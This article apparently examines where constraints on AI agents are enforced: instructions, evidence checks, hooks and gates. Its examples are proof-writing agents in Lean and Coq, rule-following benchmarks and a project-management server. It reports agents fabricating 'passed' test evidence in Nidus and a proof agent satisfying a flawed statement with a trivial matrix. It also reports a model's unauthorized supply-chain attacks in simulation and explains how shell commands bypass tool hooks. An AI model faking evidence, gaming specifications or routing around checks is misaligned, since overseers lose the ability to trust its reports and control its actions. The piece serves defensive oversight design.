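# Advisory rules, evidence checks, hooks and kernel gates: where to enforce a constraint on an AI agent

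## Four ways to hold an AI agent to a rule

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a file editor or a command line. Companies and researchers now leave agents to work for hours or days, and usually want them to follow certain rules, such as not touching the production database, not sending anything to outside addresses, and not submitting a proof with a gap. Whoever sets such a rule also has to decide where to enforce it.

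There are four main places to enforce a constraint on an AI agent. An *advisory rule* is an instruction that the model reads, and it takes effect only if the model follows it. An *evidence check* is a tool's report on the actual state of the work. It informs a decision but stops nothing by itself. A *hook* is a script that the software around the model runs when a specified event occurs, and it either flags a violation or refuses the action. A *gate* is a check in the only path to an effect, so the effect does not occur unless the check passes.

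Agents that write mathematical proofs for a program to accept or reject are a convenient case for comparing the four methods, because the program's developers have documented in some detail what it catches and what it misses.

### From the model's output to an effect

A language model only produces output. The *harness*, the ordinary software around it, turns that output into action. It passes the model its context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. In the glossary for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic lists the harness's jobs as file access, shell execution, permission checks, memory loading and the loop that chains actions together. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) adds the policies for retrying, stopping and logging.

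Suppose an agent is working on a proof and is about to change one line of a file.

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, along with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one takes.
2. The model produces a *tool call*, a structured block with the name of the editing tool and its arguments: the file, the old text and the new text. Nothing on the disk has changed yet.
3. The harness extracts the arguments and performs the edit. The file changes at this step.
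4. The harness adds the result, or an error message, to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which continues from there.

The loop repeats until the model stops producing tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." So between steps 2 and 3, ordinary software holds a written request that it can decline.

The operator doesn't get that chance with every tool. Anthropic's own servers run web search and a few other tools, and the operation has usually finished by the time the response reaches the operator's software. A single shell command can also start a program that changes a thousand files, and the harness can base its decision only on the text of the command.

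Some checks act even earlier. The company serving the model can constrain generation so that the model cannot produce a call of the wrong shape. Menzo and colleagues describe this design as valid by construction. The more common design, valid by rejection, examines the finished call and returns an error if it is malformed. Both designs establish only that a call is well formed, not that it is a good idea.

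### Proofs, placeholders and two kinds of kernel

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a language so exact that a computer can check it. Lean and Coq (now Rocq) are two of the best known. The user writes a *formal statement*, which is the claim, and then a *proof*, usually as a series of short commands from which the system builds a complete argument. Here is an unfinished theorem in Lean:

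```lean
theorem sum_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that the order of addition does not matter for natural numbers. The proof should follow, but in its place is `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The *Control flow* page of the Mathlib Manual, part of the documentation for Lean's main mathematical library, describes `sorry` as a way to stub out incomplete parts while keeping a syntactically correct skeleton. Mathematicians routinely use it while drafting.

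Lean accepts the file, prints a warning and records that the theorem depends on an axiom named `sorryAx`. An axiom is a statement that Lean takes without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. `sorryAx` is not one of them, and it makes Lean accept any statement as proved, including false ones.

If theorem B uses theorem A, and A contains a `sorry`, B also depends on `sorryAx`, even though B's own text looks finished. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor still shows double check marks beside B, and the user has to list B's axioms to detect the missing proof. Coq has similar placeholders, `admit` and `Admitted`.

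Work on AI agents uses the word "kernel" for two different things. A *proof kernel* is the part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof establishes its formal statement. An *operating-system kernel* is the part of an operating system through which programs reach files, processes and the network. The "kernel hooks" that *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proposes for observing what an agent does to files are hooks in the operating-system kernel.

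Software teams keep their code in a shared repository. A contributor proposes a change as a *pull request*, which others can inspect before anyone merges it. *Continuous integration* (CI) is the set of checks that run automatically on each proposed change. A team can leave the results for reviewers to read or configure the repository to block the merge until particular checks pass.

### FormalFlow and Aria

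FormalFlow coordinates proof-writing agents under human supervision. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used it to translate a hundred-page research proof into Lean. The theorem concerns a test in which a referee questions two provers, who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate, and checks whether their answers fit a low-degree polynomial. It is part of the proof of MIP* = RE, the result that such provers can convince a referee of any "yes" answer that an unlimited computer search would eventually find. Agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean during the 63-day project. They submitted changes as pull requests to a shared repository, and other agents reviewed each one against the paper. Human supervisors set objectives, resolved discrepancies between the paper and the formal version, and audited the final statement.

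Aria is a smaller system built around an off-the-shelf coding agent. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the expert-written proofs from the four core modules of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory, and had Claude Code write new ones. The agent had no network access or version history from which to recover the old proofs. It proved all 4,257 lemmas. In Aria, a model layer generates candidate proofs, an agent layer chooses context and strategy, and a harness layer checks every attempt. When the harness rejects a proof, it returns the failing step, the error message and the goal still to be proved, and the agent may retry up to thirty times.

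Human experts had already written the statements that Aria had to prove. In FormalFlow, agents also wrote most of the statements and definitions, so a rule about missing proof steps covers a smaller share of what could go wrong.

### One rule in four places

Take the rule "the finished proof contains no unproved step".

The easiest place to put a rule is the instructions file, a text document that the harness loads into the model's context when a session starts. FormalFlow's standing instructions, for example, require the agent to type-check every Lean file it edits and scan it for `sorry` and `axiom`. Claude Code's instructions file is named `CLAUDE.md`, and Anthropic's documentation describes its contents as "context, not enforced configuration". If an agent skips the scan, the instruction does not cause any other software to detect the omission.

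Lean's own warning is an evidence check. When the agent compiles a file with a placeholder in it, the output contains the line "declaration uses 'sorry'". The file still compiles, and other files can import the theorem and build on it, so the warning only helps if a reader acts on it. In a March 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the record of the Lean users' forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard complained of being "inundated with hundreds of warnings" on every build, and another user posted a short script that deletes the `sorry` warnings from the output. Filtering them out this way is sensible in an unfinished project. Reviewers can also use the warning to check contributions. In a May 2025 thread, a contributor to Mathlib explained that the library relied on it, together with human review of any new axiom, and called this workable as long as nobody was deliberately trying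 to fool the reviewers.

Aria puts the rule in a hook, a script that the harness runs before each call to the writing or editing tool. The script compares the proposed text with the existing file. If the change introduces `admit`, `Admitted` or a new axiom, the script returns "deny" and the edit never reaches the disk. A report-only version would let the edit through and post a notice. Lu and colleagues used both settings in FormalFlow, where several scanners at first only reported findings to reviewers and later blocked merges.

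A hook runs only on the event it is attached to. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, Claude can also create or modify files by running shell commands. A script attached only to the editing tools does not run when Claude does this.

A gate works the same way however the placeholder got into the proof. FormalFlow's *axiom audit* collects every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and compares the list with those allowed. One of its commands fails unless the main theorem depends only on the three standard axioms, and another rejects any dependency on `sorryAx`. The audit would fail even if the placeholder were in a lemma twenty files away, written by a different agent through a shell command months earlier. If work must pass the audit to be accepted, a theorem with a gap in its proof cannot be accepted as finished.

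### Three questions that separate the layers

Three questions are enough to place any check. Who runs it? What happens when it fails? Can the effect occur without it?

| Layer | Who runs the check | What happens on failure | Can the effect occur without the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory rule | The model, if it follows the instruction | Nothing outside the model | Yes |
| Evidence check | Whoever starts the tool: agent, person or build system | A report appears, and a reader decides | Yes |
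| Hook | The harness or build system, at a fixed event | A report-only hook flags the violation; a blocking hook refuses the action | Yes, by any route that does not trigger the event |
| Gate | The component that produces the effect or admits the result | The effect does not occur | No |

The last question can be answered only for a specific effect. The editing tool can't write `Admitted` into a file without going through Aria's script, so the script is a gate for that narrow effect. If the effect is the file containing `Admitted`, the script is a hook unless something also controls the other ways of writing to the file. Much of the confusion about whether a safeguard is "hard" comes from not stating the effect.

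Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) describes some hooks that run fixed code to reach a verdict and others that ask a language model to decide. Both kinds fire reliably, but only fixed code gives the same verdict every time on the same input.

Other recent schemes classify mechanisms differently. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) sorts them mainly by timing: preventive ones act before an action, detective ones during or after it, and corrective ones after something has gone wrong. A separate structural class covers mechanisms such as sandboxes. Timing is useful to know, but a check that runs before every edit can still be bypassed by another route. *ElephantBroker* (2026) separates constraints placed in the prompt, where the model decides whether to comply, from refusals at the tool call. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* comes closest to the distinction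 between hook and gate. It classes interception of tool calls at the agent's planner as mitigation, and uses "enforcement" only for a component that mediates the file, process and network effects themselves. Its formal guarantee depends only on that component.

The same tool can provide evidence, act as a hook or act as a gate, depending on where it is used. When an agent compiles a file and reads the errors, the compiler's output is evidence. Aria's harness runs Coq automatically at the end of every turn and rejects the attempt if the file fails, which makes the same kind of check a hook. If a repository blocks any change that does not compile from being merged, compilation is a gate.

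A gate still enforces only what its tool checks. A Lean file containing `sorry` compiles with a warning, so a team that requires a successful build before each merge enforces only the rule "the code compiles". To enforce "no unproved step", the team has to require the axiom audit before each merge or configure the build to treat the warning as an error.

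## Advisory rules, which the model reads and may not follow

An advisory rule can affect an agent's work only if the agent reads it. The axiom audit, by contrast, produces the same result whether or not the agent has read the rule against unproved steps.

### The places an advisory rule can sit

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow rules, distinguishes six carriers for an agent's instructions. One is the *skill*, a reusable procedure that the agent loads when a task requires it.

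| Carrier | Who usually writes it | A rule it might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Harness default | The company that makes the harness | Read a file before editing it |
| System prompt | The developer who builds a product on the model | Never expose secrets |
| Project file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` | The repository's maintainers | Put the ticket number in every branch name |
| Skill description | Whoever packaged the procedure | Save new files of this kind in a given folder |
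| Tool description | The tool's author | Pass structured parameters, not free text |
| User message | The person making the request | Keep the closing summary short |

All six reach the model as text. Developers train models to favour some carriers over others when they conflict, but this is a learned tendency, so operators can't treat it as a fixed order. Huang and colleagues tested it by giving nine models pairs of contradictory style rules, one rule on each of two carriers, and swapping the positions in half the runs. Overall, the models followed system prompts, project files and user messages about equally often. They tended to favour those three over tool descriptions, and they followed skill descriptions least. The pilot used only four pairs of rules, and only six of the nine models individually showed exactly this order.

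### Rules trained into the weights

A developer can also train a rule into the model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its research vice-president Amelia Glaese told reporters that the company had taken care "to teach Astra to stay in bounds of what the user intended" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

Training has advantages over a written instruction. A trained disposition can't drop out of the context during a long session, and a user can't remove it by editing a file. It is still advisory in the sense used here. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers used to compute a probability for each possible next piece of output. Lowering the probability of a forbidden command from one in a hundred to one in a million makes the agent much safer, but the model can still produce the command, and if it does, the harness runs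 it like any other.

In constrained generation, by contrast, the serving software sets the probability of a malformed tool call to zero, whatever the model's weights are.

Trained habits also affect how well a model follows written rules. A rule that matches what the model would have done anyway is easy to follow, which inflates the usual compliance figures. The Harness-IF results indicate roughly by how much.

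### Compliance rule by rule

Huang and colleagues compiled 642 rules, starting from the instruction files of public software projects, and built 60 coding tasks that each run over several user messages. Every task carried 25 to 35 rules, of which 10 to 27 came up in a way that could be judged. Each of twelve models attempted every task three times, which produced 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on 256 different rules.

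Claude Opus 4.7 complied most often, at 85.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 83.1%. The lowest of the twelve, StepFun-3.5, reached 72.1%.

Some of those passes are coincidence, because the model would have done the same without the rule. The team checked for this by running tasks with the rule withheld on nine models, and counted a rule as going against the default when at least five of them acted contrary to it. This test supplied the labels for slightly under half of the verdicts on such rules, and earlier curation supplied most of the others. Every model scored lower on the rules that went against the default than on the whole set, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points, and the best score fell to 78.6%. Operators usually write rules to change what the agent does, so the lower figures are probably closer to what they will see.

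Compliance also differed by carrier. It was 83.1% for rules in tool descriptions, 79.1% for project files, 78.6% for skill descriptions, 73.6% for system prompts and 54.5% for user messages. These rates can't be used to rank the carriers, because different carriers held different rules and every scored rule in a user message went against the default. Agents followed a rule about where to put skill files in all 144 scored cases when it was in the project file, and in 67% of 103 cases when it was in the skill description, but the tasks differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the carrier either.

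Agents also satisfied more of the mild preferences (90.6%) than of the outright commands and prohibitions (76.0%). Among the families of rules, they complied least with those about their output (70.9%), such as which language to reply in, and most with numerical limits (82.6%).

Agents broke rules that required an action 23.8% of the time, and rules that set a prohibition or upper limit 20.8% of the time. Working rule sets consist mostly of requirements, so omissions made up 77% of all failures. A script that refuses forbidden actions can't catch these omissions, because an agent that skips a step takes no action for the script to refuse.

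The exact percentages are uncertain. Fixed code alone decided only about 13% of the verdicts, and GPT-5.2 helped decide the rest. When Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two models agreed on 62% of the 116 verdicts that could be compared, which is only a little better than chance. Scores for the same model on the same task also moved by an average of 15.6 points across the three rounds. The penalty for going against the default seems more reliable. In the verdicts that code alone decided, it appeared for all twelve models and averaged 13 points.

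### Compliance over a long session

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MTAC-IFBench*, examined how agents follow rules as a session goes on. Their benchmark has 100 software projects, with about seven user messages each on average. A *turn* is one message and all the work the agent does in response. A policy file sets some rules at the start, and each later message can add or replace up to two. A rule stays in force until a later message replaces it, and the agent has 13 rules to satisfy in an average turn. The rules include backing up a file before changing it, writing exactly four comment lines in every code file and ending every response with "meow~".

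Eleven models worked through the projects in the Claude Code harness. Scripts checked the objective rules, and a judge agent checked the others with access to the project and the log of the model's actions. Human annotators reviewed 400 of these checks and agreed with over 92% of them, so the measurements are better supported than those of Harness-IF.

GLM-5.2 met 80.4% of the rules, the highest share, and Qwen3.5-27B met 60.6%, the lowest. The share of turns in which a model met every rule ranged from 1.1% to 12.7%. Four of the models show how performance changed over a session:

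| Model | Rules met, turns 1–2 | Rules met, turns 5–6 | Rules met, turns 9–10 | Turns with every rule met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 77.9% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 67.7% | 58.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 62.5% | 49.7% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro starts almost level with Claude Opus 4.6 but ends 18 points behind. A team that tried both models only on short tasks would have missed the difference.

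Most models had no fully compliant turns after the sixth. Part of that decline occurs because rules accumulate, and a longer list is harder to satisfy in full. Accumulation alone doesn't explain why the share of individual rules met also fell.

Agents followed isolated, static rules, such as file encoding, almost perfectly. They struggled much more to coordinate several steps, keep names and style consistent across a project, and hit exact quantities. Over time, they followed rules in the policy file better than rules in user messages. They did worse with rules that replaced earlier ones than with entirely new rules, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the old rule interferes with its replacement.

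That comparison unfairly favored the policy file, because its rules never changed. In a separate trial on 30 of the projects, the team moved the same rules between the policy file, the system prompt and the first user message. The policy file usually gave the best results, so it is reasonable to put lasting rules there rather than in the conversation.

A model could produce good software and still break rules along the way. Claude Opus 4.6 delivered 90.2% of the functions users requested and got every function right in 37% of projects, but it followed every rule in only 8.7% of turns.

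Neither benchmark measures how often an agent obeys a rule such as "do not delete the production database". Both consist mostly of rules about style and procedure, and Wen and colleagues told the model writing their rules to choose ones that an agent would be fairly likely to break without the instruction. Compliance with a serious and obvious prohibition is probably higher, but an operator would need to know how much higher.

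### What repetition does to a small failure rate

Suppose an agent obeys a rule with probability *p* at each action, independently of whether it obeys at other actions. The chance that it obeys the rule in all *n* actions is *pⁿ*.

| Compliance per action | All of 100 actions compliant | All of 1,000 actions compliant |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

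An agent that follows a rule in 99% of its actions will break it at least once in most runs of 100 actions. To complete 99% of those runs without a violation, it would have to follow the rule in 99.99% of its actions.

Real actions are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Failures often cluster. For example, an agent that misunderstands a rule may break it throughout one run and never in the others. If an agent with 99% compliance per action had all its failures in one run out of every hundred, the other 99 runs would have no violations.

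Results from Wen and colleagues suggest some clustering, but for rules within a turn, not actions within a run. If GLM-5.2 met each of 13 rules independently at its average rate of 80.4%, it would meet them all in about 6% of turns, but it did so in 12.7%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expected rate is about 1% and the actual rate was 11.1%. The comparison is rough because early turns have fewer rules, which explains some of the excess.

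Assuming that violations are independent can also overestimate the share of runs without any. Suppose each run of 100 actions contains one step where the rule seriously obstructs the task, such as a full disk that the agent could clear by deleting protected files. If the agent breaks the rule at that step every time, it complies in 99 actions out of 100, but every run contains a violation. A compliance rate measured on short tasks will also be too optimistic for longer ones if compliance falls as the session continues.

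If we don't assume that actions are independent, the chance of a clean run can be anywhere from 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative, to *p*. At 99% per action over 100 actions, the range is 0% to 99%, so the per-action rate barely narrows down the chance of a clean run. At 99.9%, the range is 90% to 99.9%, and the estimate that assumes independence is near the bottom.

The expected number of violations is *n*(1 − *p*), no matter how the failures cluster. At 99% compliance, a thousand runs of 100 actions will contain about 1,000 violations. Clustering only affects how many of those runs have at least one violation.

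### The argument against relying on instructions alone

Many engineers conclude that instructions alone shouldn't be used to enforce a rule that must never be broken. They reason that an agent doesn't always follow instructions, that it has many chances to err, and that a single violation would do too much harm.

The premise about compliance is hard to dispute in principle, given how a model produces its output. Whether the shortfall is large enough to matter is open to dispute, and it is hard to measure even for a very good model. If an agent passes 300 independent trials without a violation, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a claim of 99.99% compliance would take about 30,000 clean trials, all resembling the situations the agent will meet in use. An operator may well have a sufficiently compliant agent and no way to show it.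 That seems a better reason for caution than benchmark scores of around 80% on rules about comment lines.

Some evidence suggests that newer models comply better, so one could object that the shortfall will soon be negligible. GLM-5.2 met 80.4% of the rules in MTAC-IFBench, against 76.5% for its predecessor, GLM-5.1. Neither benchmark includes GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI reports in its safety overview for the model that it stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

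The trend isn't uniform, though. The UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target depends on. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. Mint also describes a trade-off between making a model persist when a task gets difficult and keeping it from taking unauthorized steps.

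The number of violations may not fall even if models steadily improve at following rules. If a new model breaks a rule half as often per action but its users give it tasks that take twice as many actions, the expected number of violations per task stays the same.

Most actions give an agent no opportunity to break a given rule, so even a long run may contain few chances of a violation. An agent that only edits documentation, for example, may never access the production database. But a company that runs an agent a thousand times a week has a thousand chances of a violation even if each run contains only one. Some rules also apply to almost everything an agent does. During FormalFlow's 63 days, any edit to a proof could have introduced a placeholder.

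The argument's premise that a violation does serious harm is false for most rules. If an agent skips a type check or leaves behind an unwanted document, somebody can run the check or delete the document later. The argument is convincing when nobody can undo the violation or nobody would notice it in time, as with a published password or a deleted database that has no backup.

If all the premises hold, something besides the model's own compliance has to prevent the violation, but a suitable check may not exist. For some rules, no program can decide whether an action complies, so the operator may have to choose between using a human reviewer and not giving the agent the task.

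### What instructions do better than scripts

*ElephantBroker* describes a system that combines prompt instructions with tool-call refusals. It argues for keeping the instructions because an agent that knows why an action is off limits can propose an alternative and plan with the restriction in mind. The tool-call check then catches the violations that still occur. The evaluation tested whether the software's components work as designed, but did not measure how many violations the instructions prevent.

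The reasoning is plausible. Suppose an agent has to rename a column in a customer database, and the project file tells it not to alter the live database during working hours because customers are placing orders. If the agent reads this at the start, it can prepare the change, test it on a copy and leave it for someone to run at night. If the only safeguard is a script that refuses the command, the agent may learn of the restriction only after an hour of work on the wrong plan. It may also mistake the refusal for a fault and look for another way to make the change, unless the error message gives the reason.

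Stating the reason for a rule also helps in cases the rule doesn't mention. An agent that knows a rule about altering tables is there to protect customers' orders may realise that a large reporting job could lock the same tables. A script matches only the commands and patterns its author wrote down, and no list of commands captures a standard like "what the user intended". However, an agent that can extend a rule to a new case can also persuade itself that an exception is justified.

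Instructions are also easy to change. A maintainer edits a line of text, and the next session starts with the new version. Changing a rule mid-session is less reliable, given how much trouble the agents in MTAC-IFBench had with replaced rules. Editing the project file and starting a new session is safer than announcing the change in the conversation, where the old rule is still in the context.

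## Evidence checks, which show the agent or a reviewer what is the case

An agent told to run the tests can skip them and still report that "all tests pass". The test program's output is an evidence check because it depends on what happened when the tests ran.

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* cites a New York lawyer who filed a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and described as real. Asking ChatGPT to confirm them would only have produced more text from the same source, whereas looking them up in a legal database would have shown that they did not exist.

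An evidence check also differs from a gate because work can continue whatever the result. The style score in Aria, the system that writes Coq proofs, is an example. Once Aria's harness has accepted a proof, a second agent rewrites it in better style. The harness scores each rewrite on criteria such as conciseness and reuse of existing lemmas, and returns comments on the criteria the rewrite fails. After two rounds, Aria keeps the correct proof even if it still fails some criteria. Coq's own check is a gate, because a lemma counts as proved only if Coq accepts the proof.

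### Four conditions for evidence to count

Evidence should meet four conditions before anyone relies on it:

1. A tool produced it.
2. It concerns the current version of the work.
3. The agent could not have written it.
4. Someone or something acts on it.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug and reports that the tests pass. If no tests ran, a reviewer has only the agent's claim. If the agent edited the code after the tests ran, the result applies to an older version. One way to detect this is to store the result with a *hash* of the files, a short fingerprint computed from their contents. Any change to the files gives a different hash, so the reviewer can see that the result is out of date.

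Outdated compiled files left in a project can also disrupt every later check. Aria's harness stops the agent from running its own builds, partly because a mistaken build command can leave such files behind.

Even if a tool did run on the current version, the agent may have been able to alter the evidence by editing the log file, the test script or the list of expected results. FormalFlow, the system that coordinates proof-writing agents, protects against one form of this by having its automated reviewers load their instructions from a protected copy of the repository. An agent that proposes looser review instructions therefore can't have its own proposal judged by them.

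Finally, accurate evidence makes no difference if the reviewer merges the change without opening the test results.

### How a rejection report helps an agent correct a proof

The agent itself often acts on the evidence. When Aria's harness rejects a proof, it has Coq check the changed file one step at a time, stops at the first step that fails, and sends the agent a report on the failure. The report includes the goal, which is what the proof still had to establish at that point.

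Kan and colleagues illustrate this with the theorem P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P, which states that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. A faulty attempt could look like this:

```coq
Lemma and_swap (P Q : Prop) : P /\ Q -> Q /\ P.
Proof.
  intros [HP HQ].
  split.
  exact HP.
```

| Step | What it does | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|
| `intros [HP HQ]` | Assumes that P and Q hold, and names the two assumptions HP and HQ | Q ∧ P |
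| `split` | Breaks the goal into two | Q, then P |
| `exact HP` | Offers the assumption that P holds as a proof of Q | Coq rejects the step |

The harness would report the line containing `exact HP`, the open goal Q, and an error indicating that HP proves P where Coq expected a proof of Q. The agent could then see that it needs HQ here and that HP will prove the other goal afterwards. If the harness returned only "the proof failed", the agent would have to recheck every line and might rewrite the correct `split` step.

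An agent could find this mistake by rereading three lines. That is much harder in a proof of two hundred lines, where the goal at any point depends on all the steps before it. Without the report, the agent would have to work out what was left to prove when the step failed.

Some proof commands run forever, so Coq never returns an error. The harness therefore stops any command after 300 seconds and reports a timeout, with the goal just before that command. This shows the agent that it needs a faster step.

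Each retry continues the same conversation, so the agent can see its earlier attempts and the resulting errors. Kan and colleagues also carry the conversation over to the next lemma in the file, because neighboring lemmas often need similar proofs. They reset it after at most six lemmas, since a long history dilutes the relevant material and slows the model down.

### How much the feedback contributes

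Aria's agent proved 3,373 of the 4,257 Iris lemmas, or 79.2%, on the first attempt. The average lemma took 0.51 retries, and the most difficult took 28 of the 30 allowed.

The first attempts show roughly what the agent can do without a report on the current lemma, because the harness blocks it from running Coq itself. The measure is imperfect because the conversation may contain reports on earlier lemmas. The other 884 lemmas needed about 2,170 retries in total. About two in five of those retries succeeded, which is a good rate for lemmas the agent had already failed to prove at least once.

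The rate was similar in another project. The agent proved 73% of 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries on the first attempt and 86% after one retry, so the retry resolved about half of the initial failures.

The error reports probably don't account for the whole gain from 79.2% to 100%, because each retry also gives the agent another chance to produce a proof. Language models vary their output from one attempt to the next, so the agent would probably have proved some of the 884 lemmas on a second or tenth attempt without the reports. Kan and colleagues describe no run without this feedback. To isolate its contribution, they would have to give another group of agents the same number of attempts but only a verdict of "accepted" or "rejected". A third group could receive the error message without the open goal.

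Their comparison of models does show that good feedback isn't always enough. They ran the open-source model Kimi K2.6 in the same harness as Claude Opus 4.7, on 40 lemmas with short proofs. Both proved all 40, but Opus never needed more than three retries, while Kimi sometimes needed many and once took 24. On lemmas with proofs longer than about fifty lines, Kimi often ran out of retries. It received the same kind of report as Opus but could not always find a step that worked.

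### Fabricated evidence in Nidus

Unlike Aria's agent, which cannot write its own rejection reports, the agents in Nidus could originally write their own evidence. Nidus manages software projects built by AI agents. Its server stores a project's requirements, design and test evidence in one structured file and checks every proposed change to the file before saving it (Gorinevski, 2026). Claude, Gemini and Codex agents used Nidus to build Nidus itself, a system of about 100,000 lines.

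A piece of evidence in Nidus is a short record that includes a status and a *witness*, the source that vouches for the result. During development, an agent submitted records with the witness "governance-audit" and the status "passed" for features it had never tested. Gorinevski counts 78 incidents of fabricated evidence.

These records had the right format, and a reader could not have told them apart from real ones by looking. They failed the conditions that a tool must produce the evidence and that the agent must not be able to write it. A rule requiring test evidence for every feature would not have helped, because an agent could satisfy it by typing a record.

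The repair has three parts:

- The server rejects evidence unless the witness is on a list of registered sources, such as the test system or a human review.
- Each record must contain a hash of the test files. The server computes it, and agents never handle it.
- A single operation runs the tests, computes the hash and submits the record, so an agent using it cannot submit evidence without running the tests.

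The list of witnesses alone would be weak protection, because an agent could type a registered name. Requiring a hash would add little if agents supplied it themselves, since anyone who can read the test files can compute it. A correct hash also shows only which test files existed, not that anything ran them. The single operation connects the hash to a test run. When the server saves a record, it checks only the witness and the hash, so the protection depends on agents having no other way to submit a record that contains both.

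The hash also covers the test files but not the program under test, so the record still appears valid if an agent changes the program after the tests have passed. Gorinevski describes a further rule that runs a feature's tests at delivery, which would reduce this problem. None of the three parts examines what the tests check. An agent could write an empty test, run it, pass it and receive a genuine record.

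Gorinevski claims protection against agents that fabricate evidence to save time, but not against an attacker who can modify the server. The design also assumes that the program running the tests is honest and that the people who write the rules are trustworthy. These assumptions are reasonable for a company's own project. However, there is little evidence that the repair works. All the deployments were inside one organization, and Gorinevski lists a trial on an outside project as future work.

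### Findings that did not have to stop a merge

Evidence can also be genuine and current but prove the wrong thing. One step of the proof that Lu and colleagues formalized with FormalFlow takes a quantum measurement that is almost projective, a particularly simple kind, and replaces it with exactly projective matrices close to the original. The first Lean version of this step required the matrices to be projective but didn't require them to be close to the original. The agent's proof supplied a trivial matrix on a one-dimensional space, unrelated to the measurement, and Lean accepted it.

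The compiler correctly reported that the proof established the statement in the file. But a later stage of the argument required matrices close to the original measurement, so it could not use the result. Agents first corrected the statement by restoring the link to the original measurement, and later proved it.

Someone has to compare the Lean statement with the paper to find such a defect before a later stage fails. FormalFlow assigned this work to automated review agents, which wrote all 6,426 comments that opened a discussion on a specific line of code. These comments are weaker evidence than a compiler's output because each one is another model's judgment. Lu and colleagues warn that automated reviewers can share the proving agents' bias toward getting each file to compile. But a reviewer at least has a different task from the agent that wrote the proof, and it reads the paper as well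 as the code.

The project's records show what happened to the reviewers' findings. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read 21,651 review comments and reports, including some written by humans. It identified 3,953 that claimed a definite defect or a plausible risk.

| What followed in the same discussion | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An observed repair | 713 | 18.0% |
| Acceptance without an observed code change, deferral to a later task, or no reply | 3,038 | 76.9% |
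| Other outcomes | 202 | 5.1% |

The table shows that a finding could go without an immediate repair, but not that the project ignored three-quarters of its defects. FormalFlow often turned a finding into a separate task, and a repair made there would not appear in the original discussion. Some findings were probably mistaken, and a model assigned all the labels. Agents merged reviewed changes under the project's written instructions, so unless a blocking check or a maintainer intervened, a finding delayed a merge only if an agent followed an advisory rule.

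When someone did act, the process could work quickly. On 15 April 2026, a theorem with a missing proof entered the main branch. An automated issue tracker flagged the gap, and the project reversed the change the same day. The team then added the axiom audit to catch such gaps without relying on someone to notice them. In May, review agents flagged a theorem that assumed three bounds the paper did not. A repair agent restored the paper's version and recorded the missing step as a task, which a later session completed.

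Lu and colleagues could reverse the April merge because a repository keeps its old versions. Acting on evidence after a change is much less useful if nobody can undo it.

### Accepting work only with evidence

A harness can act on evidence by automatically refusing unfinished work. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* proposes *evidence-gated submission*, in which the harness accepts a task as complete only if the record of the agent's work contains specified evidence that a program can verify.

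The proposal calls this record the agent's *trajectory*. It is a sequence of events, τ = (e₁, …, e_T), where each event has a type, a timestamp, some contents and a hash. The harness computes each hash from the event and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters an event in the middle of the record, the later hashes no longer match. That protection fails if the agent can rewrite the whole record and recompute the hashes, so the harness has to keep a copy where the agent can't edit it.

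The proposal then separates *hard* from *soft* evidence. A *verifier* is a deterministic and reasonably fast procedure that can consult an outside reference, such as a database of court decisions, but has no access to the model's internal state. An event is hard evidence for a property φ if some verifier *v* can reach a verdict on it:

v(eᵢ, φ) ∈ {ACCEPT, REJECT}

Any other event is soft evidence, because its value depends on the model's own text being correct. Here is how the distinction applies to three of the proposal's examples:

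| Claim | Soft evidence | Hard evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The patch passes the developers' tests | The agent writes that the tests pass | A new run of the test suite |
| The email cites only real court cases | The agent writes that the cases exist | A lookup of every citation |
| A database change can be reversed within ten minutes | The agent describes how to reverse it | A trial on a saved copy of the database |

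For each task, the operator lists the properties that need evidence. The harness accepts the work only if it finds hard evidence for every property and the verifiers confirm it. For a software patch, the proposal requires a record of the edit, the command that ran the tests, the test result and a commit. Hashes link the edit to the test result, so unlike the hash in Nidus, they cover the program as well as its tests.

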